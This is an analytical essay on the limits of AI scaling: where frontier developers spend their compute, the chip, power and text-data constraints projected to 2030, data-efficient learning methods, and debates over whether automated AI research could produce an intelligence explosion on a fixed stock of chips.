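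Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. That could distort comparisons with earlier models, but it can't easily explain a sharp fall in 2026. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

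It is still unclear whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see on the horizontal axis, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for any of the leading models of 2026. The fall in loss makes a return to larger training runs likely, but better data or methods could have caused part of the fall.

### Where a developer's compute goes

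Developers spend a small part of their compute budget on the final training run. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5's run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Running 70,000 chips for 125 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $420 million. At 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

That would be most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on the final training runs of all the models it released from its 2024 work. It spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, and the rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going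 public.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Final runs as share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | – |

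These shares are uncertain. A rough estimate for a single video model makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's training cost figure. The OpenAI figures rest on press reports of investor documents and on a guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

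As AI products have become popular, serving users has taken up a larger share of OpenAI's compute but a smaller share of Anthropic's. OpenAI went from using its compute mostly for R&D in 2024 to a roughly even split in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed in October 2026, shows that paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of its compute costs in the first half of 2025 and 27 percent a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took at least 66 percent. A good part of that may still be inference, since models have to generate answers both during reinforcement learning and when staff use Claude.

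A developer can therefore enlarge its final runs without buying more chips. OpenAI could have doubled the size of its final runs by raising their share of R&D compute from 10 to 20 percent, but that would have left less compute for the experiments it uses to decide which runs are worth doing.

### From the chip factory to the grid

One factory etches an AI chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer, another makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. New factories generally take years to build and equip, so large buyers order far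 ahead. Anthropic has agreed to take AMD chips from 2027 and Google's TPUs as late as 2031.

High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies it with the model's weights. It matters most when a model generates text. To produce one token from a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the processor has to read 140 gigabytes. At the H100's memory speed of about 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.14 milliseconds at full speed. Processing many users' requests together lets them share each read of the weights, but each conversation needs its own memory.

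Raw operations are therefore a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory is probably part of the reason. Manufacturers sell these chips with the memory attached, so we can't tell from sales figures alone whether processors or memory were scarcer.

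Once the chips arrive, installing them is fairly quick. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. The building and its power supply usually have to be ready first. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, and reaching 12 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic avoided part of the wait by renting Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had already built, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Because Colossus 1 already existed, the deal did not add to the world's supply of compute.

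Growth in compute also depends on the electricity grid. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million American homes. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites research that the amount of computation leading AI supercomputers do per unit of energy grows about 1.34-fold each year. At that rate, fourfold annual growth in compute requires threefold annual growth in power, which is what OpenAI reported. Another four years of threefold growth would bring OpenAI alone to 154 gigawatts, enough for about 120 million homes, or most of the households in the United States.

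New power lines and power stations usually take years to build. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use less power during peak demand.

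Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year. AI developers also have to commit early. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. Estimates of its total commitments include $518 billion from Reuters, up to $567 billion from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and $807 billion from MarketWatch. The estimates differ because the contracts mix fixed minimums with optional amounts and run for different periods, and Anthropic left the total blank in its prospectus.

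### Which link binds now

The scarce resource for serving customers is chips that are installed and running. Anthropic's prospectus describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Anthropic doesn't seem to be short of money for now, since it had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

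Heffernan thinks power may be the binding limit, which is plausible for new sites. Epoch AI puts more weight on the world's total output of chips and the spending behind it, though it doesn't think these are the limit yet. The five developers with the most compute had the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, probably less than half of what was running worldwide. As long as other users hold the rest, the leaders can outbid them for chips and increase their own compute faster than chip production grows.

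It is less clear that chips limit final training runs. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Running all of them at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days would have provided about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 20 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI can't stop serving users and running experiments for 100 days, and spreading one run over many sites is hard. Still, a tenth of the fleet could have handled a run twice the size of GPT-4.5's. OpenAI presumably expected more from other uses of the chips or, as gw suggests, didn't yet know how to make a larger run work. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in August and September 2026 for safety reasons, not for lack of chips.

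### The projection for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI projected that by 2030 a developer could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with electric power as the tightest constraint. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would have to grow about 2,000-fold to reach that size. If they were at 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, they would reach it in late 2030 by growing fivefold a year, or in 2034 by growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of chip sales.

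So far the stock of chips has kept up with the projection better than the training compute of leading models has. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, because developers focused on post-training. The largest training runs kept growing at about the old rate, but they didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating its rivals.

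A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would need 58 million H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. OpenAI would reach that number around the middle of 2028 if its compute kept growing fourfold a year. If it could spare only a tenth of its chips for the run, it would have to wait until early 2030. The projection still looks feasible, but only if the growth of the last few years continues for several more.

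Part of that growth came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening at the same rate. Heffernan quotes Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018: each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them 1.5 times as long, and had chips 1.4 times as fast. Together, these factors give about 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat less than Epoch AI measures directly. If a 100-day run got 1.5 times longer every year, it would last about 500 days after four years, and its methods would be out of date before it finished. If runs stopped getting longer, the other two factors would give only 2.4-fold growth a year.

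### When spending can no longer multiply

The leading developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI describes a case where the top two start with 20 percent and grow fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total supply, so continuing to grow fourfold a year would require much more spending on factories and data centres.

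The spending required depends on how quickly chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow by a factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.7, each year for computing power to quadruple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

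If spending stopped growing, progress would continue because better chips would still add computing power. In the long run, the total would grow by about 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at fivefold annual growth.

The usual reply is that revenue has kept pace with the cost of compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that Anthropic's revenue from April to June 2026 was up 1,368 percent on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300 percent. The company also made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that developers can't cover the cost of serving their models.

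It is weaker evidence that they can pay for the next round of growth. Anthropic had bought its capacity before demand surged, so the same chips brought in more money, and it warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue of $46 billion. Another year of rapid growth would close that gap, although Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter. But revenue can't keep multiplying much longer than spending can. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, and at that rate it would exceed the world's current economic output within three years.

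## A learning algorithm that needs less data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows about 3 percent. But people need far less text than language models do, so a better way of learning might remove the shortage of text. Some researchers are trying to learn more from the same text by using more compute. Others think a different learning algorithm has yet to be found, and that whoever finds it could do a great deal with existing chips.

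### What a person learns from

Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. An English token averages about 0.8 words, so the model saw roughly 12 trillion words, or 54,000 times as many. The 30,000 is a guess, but a talkative family or a child who reads a lot would probably change the ratio by a factor of two or three at most.

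The comparison leaves out everything a person learns without words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) counts one second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day takes in 12.6 billion tokens over 20 years, and the model still gets over a thousand times as much. The rate is a rough convention for video, though, and may be a poor guide to how much a child takes in. Children can also experiment, for example by dropping a spoon again to see what happens, whereas a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. And a brain starts with a structure that evolution has shaped, while a network starts with random weights.

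Other omissions make the model look worse than it is. No person learns dozens of languages as well as law, medicine and programming, so the gap for any single skill may be much smaller than 54,000-fold. Developers also had little reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful. In the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the AI researcher Abram Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. With a few changes to the architecture and more passes over the text, transformers reached roughly the level of GPT-2. That is far below an educated adult, but it suggests that ordinary training wastes a lot of text.

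### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024) that developers can draw on about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They start from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each of these numbers, gives 510 trillion. They think 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly is as useful as having a few times as much of it. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives about 300 trillion.

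Their original 2022 estimate was much lower and implied that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They raised it after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections of books and papers, and that models can be trained on the same text several times without much loss.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected training datasets to reach the size of the stock of text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Published figures for recent models fit the middle of that range. Kimi K2, from 2025, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the stock. If datasets grow 2.5-fold a year from there, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028. The leading American developers keep the size of their datasets secret, so theirs may be closer to the limit. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock is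 enough for a balanced training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much compute as the largest known runs. That is only a quarter of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, so a shortage of text could limit training before a shortage of electricity does.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web also holds video equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, and that all online text, including private messages, comes to 3,100 trillion. They doubt that developers will use private messages on a large scale, because of legal obstacles and because competing companies hold the messages. They also note that in 2023 Dario Amodei estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

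### How far compute can stand in for text

A developer with no more text can still train a larger model. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, this shrinks A/N^α, the penalty for limited size, but leaves B/D^β, the penalty for limited text. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and the model starts at the best balance, where the two penalties are equal. An infinitely large model would then halve the total penalty. Halving it by growing the model and the text together would take 2^(1/0.35), or about 7.2, times as much of each, and so about 52 times the compute. Under these assumptions, enlarging the model on fixed text can never reduce the loss more than a 52-fold increase in compute would if both could grow. Villalobos and colleagues put the limit at about two orders of magnitude.

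The developer can also train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are close to lossless, and that further passes quickly lose their value, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the result. Their formula implied that repetition could never hurt. In practice a model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting anything else. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, use a newer formula that includes this effect:

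L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ.

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes. The last term is the penalty for overfitting. It is zero for a single pass, grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks when there is more text.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when the amount of training text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, the same amount the hobbyist had in children's stories. With ordinary settings, the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size, and the best loss was about 3.75. They then raised weight decay, which makes memorising harder, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With that change, larger models always did better, and the curve fitted to their losses fell towards 3.43 as model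 size grew without limit.

They did better still with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models that start from different random weights. Each model tends to learn a different subset of the useful patterns in the text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles did better when each member overfit somewhat, with more passes over the data and less weight decay than would be best for a model on its own. With unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimated loss was 3.17.

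Kim and colleagues calculated how much text the ordinary recipe would need to match these losses. It would need 5.17 times as much to match the extrapolated limit, and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters. The gain stayed roughly constant up to 1.6 billion tokens. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the benefit.

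A larger estimate of the data savings, 17.5-fold, comes from further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 percent on average, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. The true gain is probably smaller, because the full-data model used the original settings. Smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and might have helped the full-data model too.

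These gains take about 11,000 times as much compute as a balanced single pass over the same text, if each of the five large models makes 16 passes, as the team's tuning rule suggests. With unlimited text, that compute could have trained a balanced model on about 100 times as many tokens, but the ensemble's gain is equivalent to having only 3.75 times as many. This comparison is slightly unfair to the ensemble, because the 3.75 figure is measured against the ordinary recipe, which also repeats its text and gets more from it than a single pass would. Applied to 15 trillion tokens, the ensemble recipe would take about 7.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly four times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

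*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to produce many models with less compute. Training runs in cycles of two passes over the data. The learning rate starts each cycle high, which pushes the model away from its last solution, then falls until the model settles. The program then saves a copy. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learns from the previous copy's probabilities for every possible next token. A small separate set of text is then used to set each copy's weight in the combined prediction.

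With 1.8-billion-parameter models and 100 million tokens, this method needed 56 passes to match eight separate models that made 256 passes between them. The eight models were about 10 times as data-efficient as a simple reference program. The new method was about 12 times as data-efficient with 256 passes, and 12.9 times with 960. Such a small gain from almost four times as much training suggests that the returns are running out. The reference program differs from Kim and colleagues' baseline, so the 12.9 isn't comparable with their 5.17.

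Extra compute can even raise the loss if the training settings are wrong. Baron and colleagues found that, on 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then got worse because it kept settings such as weight decay fixed. After tuning the settings for 110 combinations of text amount, model size and number of passes over the text, they found that doubling the passes calls for about 1.6 times as much weight decay, while doubling the text calls for a little over half as much. With these rules and ensembles, the loss kept falling and dropped below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

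Training time may also be a limit. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best possible training on repeated text can require a prohibitive number of sequential steps, so adding chips may not shorten it enough. None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on more than 3 billion different tokens, a five-thousandth of a current dataset. If a fivefold gain in data efficiency carried over to large models, it would postpone the shortage by about two years, because balanced training needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some of that gain, because it counts repeated passes.

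### The case for a missing learning algorithm

A fivefold or even thirteenfold gain closes little of a gap of a factor of thousands. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, thinks the gap exists because language models use the wrong kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that has about 100 million repeating units and starts out random. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, yet humans invented farming, science and rocket ships without any change to that design. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without an engineer adapting their brain first.

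The cortex is good evidence that an algorithm with these abilities can exist, but weaker evidence that people will find one soon, since researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works. Byrnes also believes that language models will never have these abilities, however much they are scaled up or trained further. He says he doesn't argue for this in the essay, although much of his disagreement with other researchers depends on it.

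Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks the first AGI may come out of deep learning but not out of language models. LeCun instead wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will change. In his proposed design, one network turns a video frame into a compact description, and another predicts the next description from the current one and an action. If a hand pushes a cup off a table, the second network can predict that the cup will fall without also predicting the reflections on it, as it would have to if it predicted every pixel. The system could then compare possible actions by their predicted results before acting.

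World models could be trained on the web's huge stock of video. They would still be prosaic AI, because they are networks that learn by prediction. It is still unclear whether they can learn from video what text leaves out.

Continual learning is another ability that people have and language models largely lack. Developers freeze a model's weights before they release it. A model that works on a company's accounts for a month can keep notes and reread them, but its weights don't change. Developers could keep training it on its own work, but this tends to damage older abilities by changing the weights they depend on. It also makes the model more expensive to run if each customer has different weights, because the server can't use one read of the weights from memory for several customers.

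Continual learning also depends on data efficiency. A new bookkeeper might need ten corrections to learn how a company files its receipts. If a model needs a thousand, nobody will have the patience to teach it.

Sam Altman has made a milder claim. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, quotes him as betting that there is another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus treats this as a retreat, but Altman had not found such an architecture and proposed using AI to help look for it.

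### The case that present methods will be enough

Demski finds the gap in data efficiency less persuasive than he used to. Language models began by imitating people, so human writing limited what they could do. In 2022 developers added training on human judgements, which raised the limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which doesn't depend on human judgement. Demski expects more such changes. He also notes that larger models generally need less data to learn the same thing. Developers don't have to foresee every weakness, since they can try again when an attempt fails.

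Demski's opponent in the debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, asks why anyone should expect this pattern to continue. He thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an immense search, and that people have found few of them so far. He takes the large amount of data that models need as a sign that ideas are missing. Demski does have only two examples. Both also succeeded where developers could get plenty of judgements or check results easily, and a more efficient learner would be most valuable where they can't.

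Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and replies that it may not be far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years will last more than x further years with probability

t / (t + x).

The median wait is therefore another t years, and there is a 25 percent chance that the wait is shorter than t/3. Transformers are nine years old, so there is a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance within about five years. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that a new paradigm must be decades away. But it uses only the age of the present method, and it estimates when a breakthrough of a certain size will happen, which might not be the breakthrough that AGI needs.

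He also argues that developers have little reason to look for replacements while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he says, they would test the many existing proposals, and progress would resume after a few months of confusion. OpenAI's move from larger pretraining runs to reasoning training partly fits this description, though OpenAI already had the new method when it switched.

### Would existing chips allow a sudden jump?

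A new learning algorithm might arrive when there are already more than enough chips to exploit it. Alexander points out that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They wouldn't have to do that again, so according to the overhang argument, AI could improve very suddenly.

The argument works only if the new algorithm needs little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. The two guesses roughly agree. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and a gaming chip could do a thousandth of that in just under two years. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need 17 days, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If Byrnes is right about the compute requirement,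 there is certainly an overhang. But his figure rests largely on his own opinions about which computations the brain performs.

Suppose a more modest discovery produced an algorithm that learns as much from one token as present methods learn from m tokens, with the same amount of computation per token. In the scaling law, D becomes mD, so the developer can reach the loss that previously required m times the compute. With m at 100, the developer would do best to use the same chips to train a model ten times as large on a tenth of the text. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would take almost three years to provide the same improvement, and almost seven to provide the improvement from closing the full 54,000-fold gap between a model and a person.

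This calculation doesn't apply to ensembles and repeated passes, which need less data because they spend far more compute on every token, and so use up spare chips. Only an algorithm that needs less text without a matching increase in compute would create a jump, and no published example comes close to m = 100.

A jump also requires the idea to arrive more or less complete. The transformer relied on techniques from image networks, and DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning brought only small gains until it was applied to a stronger starting model. Researchers had been assembling the parts of R1 for some time before its success, which looked sudden to outsiders. Many ideas also show their value only in large trials, which slows the search for ones that work. Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps, but he offers nuclear chain reactions, Bitcoin and wheels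 on suitcases as possible exceptions.

Even a complete algorithm might need time to learn. If it has to gather experience in sequence, as a child does, using a million chips to train a million copies won't finish any of them sooner. Faster chips, simulated experience or a way to merge what the copies have learned could solve this problem, but each would take further work. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. A large discovery could plausibly compress several years of progress into a short time, but the case for a leap all the way to superintelligence depends on Byrnes's estimate, which has hardly any direct evidence behind it.

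Published forecasts don't settle the matter, partly because they concern different events. Alexander gives a 25 percent chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. Byrnes thinks AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away. Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski gives around a 50 percent chance of a fast, self-improving general intelligence by 2029, an outcome that doesn't require a new paradigm.

### Would scarce data slow self-improving AI?

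If AI systems take over AI research, they might find the missing algorithm themselves. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether a lack of data would hinder these systems. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks it would. In Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that AI research involves many skills for which there is little recorded data, such as judging which experiments are worth running or coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first recordings would fail and learning to use them would take further months. He thinks such delays would add up to several years.

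Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for leading developers, sees a similar shortage of experts. His company needs specialists who can attack AI systems to help train models to resist such attacks, but the supply of good ones is limited. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that "the market economy will find a way."

In a longer version of the optimistic case, Forethought distinguishes between trained networks, which often generalise badly, and learning algorithms, which generalise well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network for either game. Forethought argues that automated researchers could therefore develop an efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre, then use it to learn other jobs from about as much experience as a person needs. This answers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job,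 but it assumes that the researchers find such an algorithm.

The two sides partly agree, because Reed is mainly concerned with the period before AI can do all of AI research, and Forethought also finds data bottlenecks plausible then. Forethought's confidence is about the period after that, and even then it expects some delay. Developers now improve their data by paying experts or building exercises from existing software, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples itself. AI may also face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", which means being worse at working with its own inventions than with the methods it inherited. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and a technique that an AI has just invented would have none. The problem would be greatest for a completely new learning algorithm.

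Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose three improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the pace still doubles each time. In this example, progress would stop accelerating only if the slowdown factor doubled with every step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, so that each improvement took 18 months. The factor might well grow somewhat, since each new technique moves AI further from anything people have written about. As evidence that this effect is small, Forethought notes that training data in many fields has already come close to the best that human experts can produce, plausibly without slowing software progress in those fields.

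## Whether research effort can replace compute

Finding a better learning algorithm requires testing ideas, and most tests in machine learning need chips. A million automated researchers could speed up progress enormously if they can find good ideas by reasoning and running small experiments, but most of them will spend their time waiting for chips if every idea needs a large training run. Programs that search for better methods offer some evidence about this trade-off, because developers have used them for about ten years to replace research effort with compute.

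### Searching by trial and error

Neural architecture search automates part of a designer's job. A program generates a layout for an image network, trains a network with that layout and measures its accuracy on images it hasn't seen. Then it generates more layouts like the ones that scored well. Every candidate needs its own training run, so the early searches took a lot of compute. A search could still be worth the compute, as it was with EfficientNet, because other developers could use the design without repeating the search.

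Searches for optimisers have had less effect. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 2016 search by Andrychowicz and colleagues, but nearly everyone kept using Adam.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to improve computer programs. The model rewrites parts of a program, automatic tests score each version, and the model then revises the best ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. On a $500 million training run, that would save $5 million. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by 1 percent in a little over two days.

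In 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an AI agent on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent found its first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contestants' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about what agents can do with a large budget. It is consistent with Prime Intellect's experience with the same contest, in which agents ran short of new ideas.

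### Why cheap tests matter

Faster code for multiplying matrices is easy to test, because researchers only have to run it, check the answers and time it. If each test takes ten seconds on one chip, 1,000 chip-hours are enough to test 360,000 candidates. If testing an architecture means training a small model for an hour on one chip, the same budget covers 1,000 architectures. A single training run like GPT-4.5's would take about 210 million chip-hours.

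Small tests of an architecture can also be wrong because its advantage, unlike the correctness of code, may vanish when the model grows. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A search that relies on small models will pick many of these innovations.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with running models efficiently than with designing architectures. But the parts that are easy to test often have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Amdahl's law also limits the benefit. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the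 likely result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part accounts for most of the compute.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has recently become extremely good at, because both reward persistence in collecting easy wins. This seems right about optimising code. But checking a formal proof takes very little compute, while the only sure test of a new pretraining method is a large training run.

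### The ceiling when chips are fixed

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is the effective amount of research, K is experiment compute and L is research effort by people or AI. The weight on compute is a, and the elasticity of substitution between K and L is σ. If K and L both start at 1, so does Y.

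Now hold K at 1, set a to 0.5, and let L grow. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L).

As L grows, the second term approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2. With σ at 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the limit is 0.5^(−4), or 16. If σ is 1 or more, Y grows without bound.

| Elasticity σ | Y when L = 10 | Y when L = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
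| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Even a ceiling of 16 would permit rapid progress, since a field that does 16 times as much effective research might get through several years of work in a few months. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so doubling experiment compute doubles it. It depends on the weight a as well. At an elasticity of 0.5, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10.

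The formula can also describe the tasks within research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these tasks as complements, with an elasticity below 1, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Better AI can learn some of those tasks, which reduces this limit. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which AI can't remove by learning another skill.

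Whitfill and Wu show why the elasticity matters so much for a software intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt = θA^φ Y^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If σ is above 1, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, Y grows without limit, and progress explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, Y hits its ceiling, so an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1. In that case a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

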